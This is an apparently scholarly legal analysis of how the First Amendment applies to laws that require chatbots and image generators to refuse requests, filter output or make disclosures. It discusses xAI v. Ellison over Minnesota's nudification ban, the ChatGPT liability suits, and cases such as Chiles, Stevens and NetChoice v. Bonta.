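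The suits against OpenAI may give judges another chance to decide whether an AI system's output counts as speech. In February 2026, a California Superior Court judge grouped many of them as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarizes the motion behind the order, which discussed eight of the cases. Five of those eight involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

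Two other California rulings that spring were decided on other issues. Judge Richard Seeborg let a federal wrongful-death suit against OpenAI continue because parallel state cases would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked for about three weeks, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. If users have a right to receive a chatbot's output, an order like Kahn's restricts that right, but only for one person and in response to a specific alleged threat.

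The parties have raised the speech question in a Florida suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the company could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026, a victim's widow, who says ChatGPT helped plan the attack, told the court that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

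Damages can restrict a chatbot's answers as effectively as a statute. The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* suggests that lawsuits may end up affecting users most. A developer that fears liability for harmful advice will block whole subjects, including some of the information users find most useful.

### Advice from a chatbot after *Chiles*

A state might argue that giving medical or psychological advice is conduct, even when a chatbot does it entirely in words. *Chiles*, the 2026 decision on talk therapy, makes this argument much harder. Under that decision, a state cannot turn a licensed counselor's words into conduct by calling them "treatment," so it is unlikely to avoid the First Amendment by calling a chatbot's words a "service."

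Colorado also argued that its law resembled malpractice suits, which have long punished bad advice. Justice Neil Gorsuch answered that a malpractice plaintiff must prove an injury caused by a breach of the professional's duty, and that these demanding requirements may leave enough room for protected speech. Under Colorado's law, a counselor could lose her license just for expressing the forbidden view, even if it injured no one.

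Like a malpractice plaintiff, Garcia had to connect the defendants' failures to her son's death. A law requiring chatbots to refuse certain requests is closer to Colorado's law, since the state can penalize the developer for an answer that harmed nobody. A court could therefore let families sue over chatbot advice and still strike down a statute forbidding the same advice.

Colorado also relied on its power to license professionals, an argument that is even weaker for chatbots. The state conceded that life coaches and other people without a license could lawfully give the advice it forbade counselors to give. Gorsuch added that licensing laws have traditionally set qualifications rather than dictated opinions. A state would have a stronger case against a chatbot that poses as a licensed therapist, as some of Character.AI's characters allegedly did, because the state could treat the false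 credential as fraud.

Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that *Chiles* "dramatically shrinks" the power to limit what professionals say. NetChoice concludes that the "labeling game" is over. Both are probably right that states can no longer rely on labeling speech "conduct." But Colorado was regulating a human counselor's conversations, and nobody doubted that she was speaking. States will surely ask courts to judge rules for health chatbots under the more lenient test that Kagan left open for viewpoint-neutral rules.

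### Which argument would lead to strict scrutiny

A developer challenging a law that requires an AI system to refuse requests needs to win on only one of the three theories, though each theory covers different requests. If the court accepts any of them, the law restricts somebody's speech, and a law that forbids a particular subject is almost always content-based.

| Request that the law makes the chatbot refuse | Developer's expression | User's expression | Listener's right |
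|---|---|---|---|
| Revise a novelist's chapter about a character's suicide | Weak, unless the developer made a deliberate choice about such fiction | Strong | Strong |
| Explain how to fast for three days | Weak, with the same exception | Weak | Strong |
| Write and run a program that breaks into a hospital's network | Weak | Weak | Weak, because the program acts without anyone reading it |

The developer's claim is strongest when a law overrides a deliberate policy, such as a decision to discuss fasting frankly with adults. A developer whose own rules already forbid an answer, such as a description of suicide methods, has the weakest claim because it can't easily argue that a law requiring the same refusal suppresses its message. It can still object that the law's definition covers answers it wants to give.

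The user's claim would protect the novelist but do little for someone who only asks a question. It might therefore support a challenge to particular applications of a law more readily than a facial challenge.

Protection for a chatbot's answers to ordinary questions depends mainly on the listener's right to receive them, so a court would probably have to accept that right before applying strict scrutiny to most laws that require chatbots to refuse requests. The developer would also need standing to assert the right on users' behalf, which Judge Conway allowed in *Garcia*. The Ohio ruling on minors' rights weighs against standing, but a law that makes a chatbot refuse everyone also burdens adults.

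Even then, a court would not automatically apply strict scrutiny. The pharmacy case recognized consumers' interest in drug prices, but commercial speech still gets less protection than political speech. A court could similarly recognize a right to read machine-written text, but treat it as weaker than the right to read human writing and apply intermediate scrutiny. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, argues that "many chatbot outputs are protected speech," which leaves open how strongly the First Amendment protects them. To get strict scrutiny, a developer would have to persuade the court that a reader's interest in an answer is just as strong when a machine composed it.

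## Laws that require an AI system to refuse

A law that requires an AI system to refuse a request keeps the output from every user, including adults who could prove their age. A state defending such a law therefore can't argue that adults can still see the material, an argument that helped Texas keep its age check for pornography.

The first major test is *xAI v. Ellison*, a challenge to a Minnesota law against AI tools that undress people in photographs. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the image generator Grok Imagine, sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, in July 2026. The rulings so far decide only whether the state may enforce the law during the case, but both sides have already made most of the arguments that a refusal law is likely to raise.

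### The Minnesota statute

At a House hearing in February 2026, three women testified that a man they had trusted had used AI to make sexual images of them. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had used a family photo from her private Facebook account and had done the same to more than 80 other women, according to the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. Only one of the 198 legislators who voted on the bill opposed it.

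The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service. They must not let a user "nudify" an image or video with the service, or do it on a user's behalf. The act also bans advertising such a service. An image is nudified if it meets both of these conditions:

- it shows an "intimate part" of an identifiable person that the original image did not show;
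- it is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the intimate part belongs to that person.

The act uses the definition of "intimate part" in Minnesota's criminal code. The *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (Minnesota Legislature, 2025) list the primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast "of a human being." The list does not distinguish men from women or bare skin from covered skin, so, read literally, it could cover an edit that puts a man in running shorts.

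The act exempts services that require a user's "technical skill," meaning substantial skill and judgment by a human creator. It therefore allows a service in which users retouch photos by hand, but not one in which they only type a request.

The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the image can also sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages. The act has no exception for consensual images, for news or art, or for a company that took every reasonable precaution.

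### Overbreadth

xAI accepted that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nude images of others without their consent. It objected that the statute covers much more. The complaint called it "an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech and the tools of visual expression," as Carmenaty (2026), in *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota’s AI “nudification” ban*, reported.

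The company's examples included shirtless men, people in swimwear, and a satirical picture of the politicians JB Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers, according to Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*. The state replied that the act exempts parody because nobody would reasonably believe a parody. But the act's test is whether a viewer would believe that the *body part* belongs to the person, not whether the event took place. A viewer could know that the two men never wrestled and still believe the bare chests are theirs. The state added that satirists could make such pictures with Photoshop, but they would not need to if the act already exempted parody.

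The state conceded more than it needed to when it agreed that the act covers using an AI tool to show a fully clothed person in a Speedo. It argued that people have a dignitary interest in choosing how much of their body to show. That interest is real, and in January, after an international backlash over sexualized images of women and children, xAI itself announced measures to stop the Grok account from editing real people into bikinis and underwear, according to the Free Speech Center's *Elon Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning nudification technology*. But no court has yet recognized a general power to ban unflattering or immodest pictures of public figures.

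The state answered the question of consent by saying that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. This works for most people, but not for a patient who wants to see how her body might look after breast reconstruction, because she can't photograph a result that doesn't exist yet.

A facial challenge also requires comparing the act's lawful and unlawful applications, and the state had the better evidence on this point. xAI said that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. It offered no comparable count of lawful images that the act would block. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) also cites an estimate that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to depict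 children. The 3 million figure is weaker evidence than the state might want, because some sexualized images may be protected. If many of them showed adults in bikinis, a court would first have to decide whether the First Amendment protects those images.

### Whether the act regulates a tool or a picture

Minnesota's main argument for a lenient test was that the act regulates what a product can do. The state relied on *Corley*, the DVD decryption case, and on a 2024 decision that compared selling decryption tools to selling lock picks for breaking into bookstores. On this view, Grok Imagine's editing feature is like a lock pick, and the pictures it produces are irrelevant.

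The comparison doesn't fit very well. A decryption program does the same thing whatever is on the disc, but whether Grok Imagine breaks Minnesota's law depends on what the finished picture shows. The same feature can lawfully replace a man's coat with a raincoat. After *Chiles*, the talk-therapy decision, a court is unlikely to treat a rule as regulating conduct if officials can apply it only by looking at the picture. The state also argued that the act addresses the harm these images do, whatever idea they convey. That might persuade a judge who shares Justice Elena Kagan's view that laws that regulate content but not viewpoint deserve a milder test.

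The state also argued that xAI has no speech of its own at stake and cannot assert its users' rights. xAI already forbids nudification and has sued users for it, so in the state's view the company opposes the users whose rights it invokes. Similar reasoning kept NetChoice from asserting minors' rights in Ohio. The argument is strong against xAI speaking for users who want to nudify a photo of a classmate, but weak when the user is a satirist or someone whose harmless request Grok refuses because xAI fears a penalty, since those users want the same thing as the company.

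### The delay and the injunction

Governor Tim Walz signed the act on May 7, 2026, and it was due to take effect on August 1. xAI sued on July 27 and asked for emergency relief two days later. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on July 31 because xAI's wait of nearly three months "suggests that harm is not immediate" (Frank, 2026, *Order*). He had asked the parties to agree on terms that would apply until a regular hearing, but they could not.

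*DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the US Justice Department then filed in support of xAI. Frank still denied a preliminary injunction on September 4. He wrote that if xAI had "genuinely feared irreparable harm," it would have acted sooner, and that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" toward the state. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and left them for later. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

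By then xAI had changed its product. According to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026), the company said it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota, added restrictions that apply only there, and moderated over 10% more of those users' image-editing prompts. Ticong reports that these changes counted against xAI's request. The state had argued that any financial loss was small because the company could simply adjust the tool.

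This leaves a developer to choose between complying, which makes urgent harm hard to show, and risking $500,000 for each image. It also overlooks users, who may have lost the ability to make lawful edits as well as unlawful ones. The increase in moderation is some evidence of that loss, though xAI's figure does not separate lawful requests from unlawful ones.

Frank's point about delay is harder to dismiss. Minnesota also banned prediction markets in May, with the same effective date. Challengers to that ban sued between May 19 and June 3, and a judge ruled on July 27, the day xAI filed its complaint.

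On October 2, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota, granted xAI an injunction during the appeal in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons. xAI had disputed the finding of delay and told the court that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against such images, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The judges may have thought xAI was likely to win, or only that the possible penalties were too large to leave in place.

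xAI had asked Frank to bar enforcement only against xAI, so other companies may not be covered, although news reports described the whole law as being on hold. The attorney general is also the only defendant, so an order against him would not necessarily stop a person in a nudified image from suing under the act. The appeal was still open in November, when Kosseff (2026) suggested in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that it may settle what state of mind an AI company must have before a state can hold it liable.

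### Election deepfakes

In February 2026, the same appeals court had refused to block another Minnesota law on AI images, a 2023 law that makes it a crime to spread deepfakes meant to influence an election. Mary Franson, a state legislator, waited 16 months before asking for an injunction, and Chief Judge Steven Colloton wrote that this undercut the usual "sense of urgency," according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Her fellow plaintiff, Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, had lost in the trial court because the judge thought his labeled videos would not deceive anyone and so fell outside the law. Neither court decided whether the law is constitutional.

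Musk's social media platform X filed its own suit against the law in April 2025. According to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025), X objected that the state was replacing platforms' judgment about content with its own and threatening to hold them criminally liable for mistakes. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told Newsday he was "almost positive" that courts would strike the law down.

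Kohls had more success in California. In July 2024 he posted a mock campaign ad in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire." California then passed A.B. 2839, which banned the knowing or reckless distribution of certain deceptive election content, and A.B. 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such content. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez blocked most of A.B. 2839 in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel." A.B. 2839 allowed labeled parody, but the required label was so large that it would have filled Kohls's screen. In August 2025 Mendez struck down A.B. 2839 under the First Amendment and A.B. 2655 under Section 230.

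Mendez thought California could rely on counterspeech, because opponents, journalists and voters can point out that a political video is fake. Counterspeech does much less for someone in a fake nude image, because her classmates may know the picture is fake and still share it. Minnesota can therefore explain better than California could why counterspeech, the most obvious alternative to its law, is inadequate. But Minnesota's statute is weaker in one respect, because it lacks A.B. 2839's requirement that the person spreading the content acted knowingly or recklessly.

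### Banning a category of images

Two Supreme Court decisions limit a legislature's power to forbid images because of what they depict. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the trade association that later lost the Texas age-check case challenged the Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996. The Act extended the ban on child pornography to any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaged in sexual conduct, including computer-generated images that involved no child.

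The Court had held in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that child pornography is unprotected even when it is not obscene, because making it requires the abuse of a child. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that a virtual image records no crime and that producing it creates no victim. The government argued that such images encourage pedophiles and help them seduce children. Kennedy answered that a mere tendency to encourage crime does not justify a ban on speech. He also noted that the statute might have covered films of *Romeo and Juliet*.

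The government's remaining argument was that realistic virtual images would make it hard to prosecute people for real ones, because any defendant could claim that the child did not exist. Kennedy replied that the government may not "suppress lawful speech as the means to suppress unlawful speech." Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result only because no defendant had yet escaped conviction this way. He left open whether a narrower law might be valid if technology changed, a question that image generators have made much less hypothetical.

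The plaintiffs did not challenge a separate provision on *morphed* images, which are innocent pictures of real children altered to look sexual. Kennedy noted that such images harm actual children and are closer to the material in *Ferber*. Many nudified pictures of minors fit this description.

*United States v. Stevens* (2010) prevents legislatures from creating new categories of unprotected speech just because the speech seems harmful and worthless. Robert Stevens had sold videos of dogfights and was sentenced to 37 months in prison under a federal law against depictions of animal cruelty. The government proposed that courts weigh the value of a category of speech against its harm to society, which Chief Justice John Roberts called "startling and dangerous." The Court struck down the law as overbroad because it covered any depiction of illegal killing, including ordinary hunting videos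 sold where that kind of hunting is unlawful. It did so even though the statute exempted work with serious value and prosecutors promised to use it only for extreme cruelty.

Minnesota therefore cannot defend its act by saying that nudified images are vile and contribute little to public debate. It has to show that the images fit an existing category of unprotected speech or that the act passes the test for laws that restrict protected speech. *Stevens* also suggests that the swimwear problem is serious, because the Court judged the law by what its text covered and not by the cases that prompted it.

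### Penalties for mistakes

The act's greatest weakness may be that it doesn't require proof of fault. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of Eleazar Smith, a Los Angeles bookseller, for possessing an obscene book for sale. Obscenity is unprotected, but the city had not been required to prove that Smith knew what was in the book. Justice William Brennan reasoned that a bookseller who is liable for every book will stock only the ones he has read, so the public will lose lawful books too.

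An AI company faces a similar choice when it sets the threshold for refusing. It cannot perfectly tell prohibited requests from lawful ones, so it can reduce one kind of mistake only by making more of the other, unless it builds a better classifier. Suppose that Minnesota users send an image generator a million editing requests, of which 1,000 would produce a prohibited picture. The company can choose between two settings, with invented error rates:

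| Setting | Prohibited requests blocked | Lawful requests refused | Prohibited pictures produced | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 95% | 1% (9,990) | 50 | $25 million |
| Stricter | 99.5% | 8% (79,920) | 5 | $2.5 million |

The stricter setting prevents 45 more prohibited pictures but refuses 69,930 more lawful requests. It reduces the maximum penalty by $22.5 million, or about $322 for each additional lawful request refused, which is far more than any company earns from editing a photo. Even if a court imposed only a hundredth of the maximum, the company would save $3.22 per refusal, which is probably still more than the edit is worth to it.

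The company would therefore choose the stricter setting or disable the feature. Users who are refused a lawful edit can't sue under the act, so it gives the company no incentive to refuse fewer requests. A legislature might accept this result, since 45 people would avoid a serious violation and most of the refused users would lose a picture of little importance. But the 69,930 refusals would burden lawful users, and under strict scrutiny the state would have to show that no less restrictive rule would work as well.

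A fault requirement is the obvious candidate. If the state could penalize a company only for knowingly or recklessly producing prohibited pictures, a company with a good screen would owe nothing for the 50 that slipped through, and would have less reason to refuse so many other requests. Minnesota replied that xAI knows about the abuse on its platform and cannot ignore it. That supports holding xAI liable under a recklessness standard, but it is not a reason to hold a more careful company liable too.

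### Refusing obscene images and child sexual abuse material

Suppose a statute requires image generators to refuse to create obscene images or sexual images of real children. The First Amendment largely does not protect either kind of image, so a court would probably apply rational-basis review to the core of the law, whether or not an AI system's output is speech.

*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), which a user might cite, protects the private possession of obscene material at home, but the Court held two years later that this does not create a right to have someone deliver it. A company that generates an obscene image on its servers and sends it to a customer looks more like a distributor than like a person who keeps a film at home. A law against running software that generates such images on one's own computer would be harder to defend.

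Appeals courts have generally upheld bans on morphed images of children, though for different reasons. In *United States v. Anderson* (2014), a man had pasted his underage half-sister's face onto a picture of adults having sex. The Eighth Circuit declined to treat the image as automatically unprotected, because nobody had abused a child to make it, but it applied strict scrutiny and upheld his conviction. The decision should help Minnesota defend its act where the person in the picture is a child.

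A law that extended the duty to every sexual image of an imaginary child would conflict with the 2002 decision. A legislature could cover the obscene images, as Congress did in 2003. It might also argue, following Justice Thomas, that investigators can no longer tell generated images from photographs, but it would need evidence that this is defeating prosecutions.

Even the narrow statute would be hard to comply with. Under the *Miller* test, a jury applies community standards to a finished work as a whole, whereas an image generator must accept or refuse a request for a single picture within seconds. A developer liable for every error would make its system refuse figure drawing and medical illustration as well. The statute would very likely be upheld if it imposed liability only for knowing or reckless violations.

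### Refusing to undress people without their consent

A better version of Minnesota's law would cover realistic images of an identifiable adult's exposed genitals, buttocks or female breasts, made without that adult's consent. It would require fault and exempt medical uses and matters of public concern. It would not cover images of people in swimwear or of shirtless politicians.

The law would still be content-based, and adult nudity is not generally obscene, so the state should expect strict scrutiny. Its best precedent is *State v. Casillas* (2020), in which the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a ban on spreading private sexual images without consent passed strict scrutiny. The attorney general cited the case to show that such images are unprotected, but the court did not put them all in an unprotected category. The actual holding may help the state more, since few laws restricting speech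 pass strict scrutiny. However, the court relied on the law's requirements that the defendant spread the image intentionally and know, or have reason to know, that the person had not consented. H.F. 1606 has no equivalent requirements.

*Casillas* also concerned real images that someone had shared. A fake reveals nothing true about a person's body, so the injury is closer to humiliation or defamation than to a breach of confidence. A generator also creates the image before anyone has shared it. xAI argued that the state could instead punish sharing under Minnesota's existing deepfake law and the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them on request.

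Minnesota replied, fairly persuasively, that removal works only after someone has found the image, and prosecution works only if the police can identify the offender. According to evidence submitted to the legislature, more than half of victims do not know who made the images. The state compared a rule against sharing to setting out buckets instead of fixing a leak. It also argued that the picture injures the person depicted as soon as it exists, even if only the user who requested it ever sees it. That claim is more doubtful, because it would apply equally to a private pencil sketch, which the act allows.

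A consent exception is hard to apply because a generator cannot determine from a photograph whether the person in it agreed. The company could require a live selfie and match it to the photo, but that is an identity check, with the usual risks to stored data. It could also refuse every such request, which would leave the exception with little practical effect. A legislature could reasonably let companies choose between these options. This statute has a good chance of surviving strict scrutiny, and a much better chance than the law Minnesota passed.

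### Refusing dangerous technical information

Suppose a third statute requires chatbots to refuse any request for information that could help someone cause serious injury. That would cover much of chemistry, medicine and computer security. If the answers are protected speech, a court would apply strict scrutiny and almost certainly strike the statute down.

The state might argue that dangerous instructions are speech that aids a crime, which the First Amendment does not protect. The leading case is *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997). Paladin had published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. In 1993 James Perry followed many of its instructions when he murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse in Maryland. Horn's former husband had hired him. The families sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders, and the Fourth Circuit held that the First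 Amendment did not bar their claim.

The decision depended on Paladin's unusual agreement, made to get an early ruling, that the court could assume it intended to help murderers and knew that they would use the book. The judges stressed that a publisher who merely foresees that somebody may misuse information is in a different position. In *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine* (1987), another appeals court overturned a damages award against a magazine over the death of a 14-year-old who had attempted a dangerous sexual practice. The magazine had described the practice but had not set out to encourage him to try it.

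A chatbot developer is usually more like the magazine than like Paladin. It knows that a few of its millions of users are dangerous, but it does not want to help them and seldom knows who they are. The doctrine would fit better if a user said he planned to poison his neighbor and the chatbot kept answering. Even then, a court would have to decide whether the company knows what a user has told its software when no employee has read the conversation.

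Since 1999, it has been a federal crime to teach someone how to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction while intending that the student use it for a violent crime, or knowing that the student plans to. Without that intent or knowledge, teaching the same material to mining engineers is lawful. Challengers would cite this law as a less restrictive alternative to requiring AI systems to refuse everyone.

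A state might have a stronger case if it required chatbots to refuse only a short list of requests, such as step-by-step instructions for producing a dozen named nerve agents or for making named pathogens spread more easily. The interest in preventing mass deaths is as compelling as any, and developers would know what to block. The state could also cite the 2010 decision on material support for terrorists, one of the few in which the Supreme Court has upheld a restriction on speech under such demanding review. But the law in that case applied to help given to designated terrorist groups, not to information for the general public.

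The state would still have to show that the refusals achieve something. If the same instructions are in a university library, challengers will say that the law burdens students without stopping anyone. The state could answer that a chatbot corrects a novice's mistakes, which no book can do. To support that answer, it would need experiments comparing people who had a chatbot with people who had only the library and a search engine. It would also have to explain why controls on ingredients and laboratory orders are not enough.

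There is little precedent on this point. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the author said he had relied on public sources. Other publications then printed similar material, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. A state defending its list could cite the judge's concern about nuclear war. The developer could reply that the order failed because the information was already public.

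## Laws that require filters, risk assessments and disclosures

A state can regulate how a company builds and documents its service instead of forbidding particular outputs. It might require a filter, a written risk assessment, or a public summary of a model's training data. Courts have treated laws that make a company block or judge speech more harshly than laws that make it state facts about its product.

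### Filters in public libraries

The Supreme Court upheld a filtering law in *United States v. American Library Association* (2003). The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 offered public libraries federal grants and discounted internet access if they installed software to block obscene images and child pornography, and to keep minors from seeing images harmful to them. The trial court had struck the act down after finding that filters wrongly blocked thousands of harmless pages.

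The justices reversed by six votes to three, without a majority opinion. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four of them, reasoned that Congress may decide what its money pays for and that libraries that object can refuse it. He also compared filtering to a librarian's ordinary decision not to stock pornography. He was not very concerned about wrongly blocked pages, because an adult could ask a librarian to unblock a page or turn off the filter. The government's lawyer had said the adult would not need to give a reason.

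Justice Anthony Kennedy's vote depended on adults being able to have the filter disabled. If a librarian would do so without significant delay, he wrote, "there is little to this case." An adult who met real obstacles could still bring an as-applied challenge. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, answered that people can't know whether to ask for a page when the filter has hidden it from them.

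A legislature could probably rely on this decision to fund school chatbots only if they include a filter. The condition would have to stay within the funded program. In 2013 the Court struck down a rule that made health groups adopt a policy against prostitution to receive federal money for fighting AIDS. A state could therefore require a filter on the chatbot it buys, but probably not on the one the company sells to everyone else. If a law required the filter directly, the developer could not avoid it by turning down the funding.

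### The Texas filter mandate

Texas's SCOPE Act (H.B. 18) applies to services where users have profiles and post content for each other. It requires these services to implement a strategy to keep known minors from seeing material harmful to minors, as well as content that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" suicide, self-harm, eating disorders, substance abuse, stalking, bullying, harassment, grooming or sexual exploitation.

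Judge Robert Pitman blocked the filter duty on August 30, 2024, two days before it was due to take effect. He applied strict scrutiny and found that the duty restricted too much speech while leaving obvious gaps. For example, a teenager could still read the philosopher Peter Singer's defense of assisted suicide on Google Books but might be unable to watch his lectures on YouTube. Pitman also found politically charged terms such as "grooming" too vague, as PetaPixel's *Judge Rules Social Media Companies Aren't Obligated to Block 'Harmful' Content* (2024) reported. In February 2025 he blocked the duty again in a second suit that students and other users brought with FIRE's help.

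On July 24, 2026, a Fifth Circuit panel upheld the first injunction for a different reason. In *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*, Judge Dana Douglas (2026) held that Section 230 overrides the filter duty, so she did not decide whether the duty violates the First Amendment. Texas had argued that it would penalize companies only for disobeying the statute, not for harm from users' posts. Douglas replied that the duty still required companies to monitor and remove other people's content. She added that the state's argument would let legislatures turn any injury claim that Section 230 bars into a statutory duty.

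Judge James Ho dissented on this point. He thought Section 230 did not apply because the act regulated the companies' own curation, which is expression under *Moody*. But a law that sets standards for that expression by topic is content-based. Ho also thought the First Amendment let states shield children from harmful content, but *Brown*, the video game case, limits that power much more than he suggested.

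The panel vacated the second injunction because the users lacked standing. One of them, Brandon Closson, posts about living with bipolar disorder. He feared that platforms would hide his posts from minors, including a humorous video that warned against one last binge before getting sober. A YouTube executive had said that the company "may" have to block everything that mentions self-harm. Douglas found that statement too speculative because it did not show what YouTube was likely to do. On this reasoning, people who fear losing a chatbot's answers would have trouble suing before a law takes effect, but the developer could sue because the law would regulate it directly.

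The full Fifth Circuit has since agreed to rehear the case, which under its rules normally cancels the panel's ruling. An AI developer could not count on Section 230 anyway, because a chatbot composes its own replies. Pitman's First Amendment analysis is therefore more relevant to an AI filter mandate than the panel's decision, although he is a single trial judge.

### Filter mandates for AI

Some states already have such mandates for companion chatbots. Alston & Bird's *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026) explains that these laws may require operators to take reasonable measures to keep known minors from receiving sexually explicit output or output that promotes self-harm. A rule on explicit material is fairly safe if it stays within the harmful-to-minors definition. If a court treats the output as speech, the rule on self-harm would probably face strict scrutiny, as the Texas law did.

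The word "promotes" is also hard to apply. If a 16-year-old asks a chatbot to explain why Sylvia Plath's speakers find death attractive, reasonable people could disagree about whether a good answer promotes suicide. The state would then struggle to prove that a filter works, because nobody can measure its error rate without first agreeing on which answers it should block. The filter tests in the COPA trial avoided this problem because testers could usually recognize an explicit page. A rule against encouraging users to hurt themselves, or telling them how, would be easier to follow and to test.

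Companies have less reason to block harmless answers under a duty to take reasonable measures than under Minnesota's penalty for every prohibited image, but the word "reasonable" leaves some uncertainty about what they must do.

If the filter applied to adults too, the state would need something like the librarian who turns off a library's filter on request. The closest equivalent would be a setting that lets adults turn off the filter immediately without giving a reason, though the company would first have to establish who is an adult. Without such a setting, the mandate would affect adults much as a ban on the output would.

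### Compelled speech and the *Zauderer* test

Laws on risk assessments and disclosures raise a different problem because they require companies to speak. The First Amendment generally protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court applied this principle even to statements of fact, striking down a North Carolina requirement that professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past donations had gone to charity.

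Advertisers get less protection from disclosure requirements. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, ran a newspaper advertisement for women injured by a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission, reasoning that an advertiser has little constitutional interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of his services.

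Under the *Zauderer* test, a required disclosure must be reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and must not be unduly burdensome. The test is close to rational-basis review, but it applies only to disclosures that are commercial, factual and uncontroversial. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial disclosures that are disputed, and strict scrutiny to non-commercial disclosures whose subject the law specifies.

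Courts do enforce the requirement that a disclosure be "uncontroversial." In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient test to a California law that made anti-abortion pregnancy centers post a notice about state-funded abortions. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit refused to apply it to a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate, because most regulators disagreed with the international agency that had called it a probable carcinogen. A law requiring every chatbot to warn that AI may cause human extinction would face the same objection, even though some researchers take that risk seriously.

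### Reports on harmful content

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code required businesses to write a report before offering a new online service that children were likely to use. They had to assess, among other things, whether the service's design could expose children to harmful content, and plan how to reduce that risk before children got access. The state could demand the report but had to keep it confidential.

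The Ninth Circuit held in August 2024 that this duty likely violates the First Amendment. Judge Milan Smith (2024), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, wrote that it compelled businesses "to opine on potential harm to children" and in effect made them censors for the state. Confidentiality did not change this conclusion, because a company still has to form and express the opinion. Smith applied strict scrutiny and found that California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging companies to offer voluntary filters.

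The ruling leaves room for other disclosure requirements. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Portion of California AADC* (2024), from a group that had supported the law, stresses that the invalid duty required companies to assess how their handling of data might lead children to harmful content. Smith suggested that California could instead have required disclosures about data practices and product design that did not ask about harmful content. He also accepted that a duty to measure other kinds of risk might be lawful. A company can report how often its app sends notifications after midnight without deciding which ideas are bad for children.

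A second law failed for a similar reason less than three weeks later. California's A.B. 587 required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how their terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment, foreign political interference and drug distribution. They also had to report how many posts they had flagged in each category. The trial judge had applied *Zauderer*, reasoning that a company only had to describe its existing policies.

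Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, disagreed because the reports were not advertisements and the companies had no economic motive to write them. The reports would also reveal what a company thought about disputed questions, such as whether a slogan from a campus protest is hate speech. California called the law a transparency measure, and Smith asked, "transparency into what?" The state did not try to defend the reports under strict scrutiny. Smith suggested that a law might instead require a company to say whether it moderated a category without having to define it, but he did not decide whether such a law would be valid.

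Smith's distinction is harder to apply to a company that has already published its definition of hate speech, because copying the definition into a form reveals no new opinion. Smith answered that writing a belief into a policy does not make it commercial speech, and worried that otherwise almost any disclosure by a business would qualify for lenient review. That worry is sound, but under his rule even a factual count of removed posts can fall outside *Zauderer* if the state chooses politically sensitive categories for the count.

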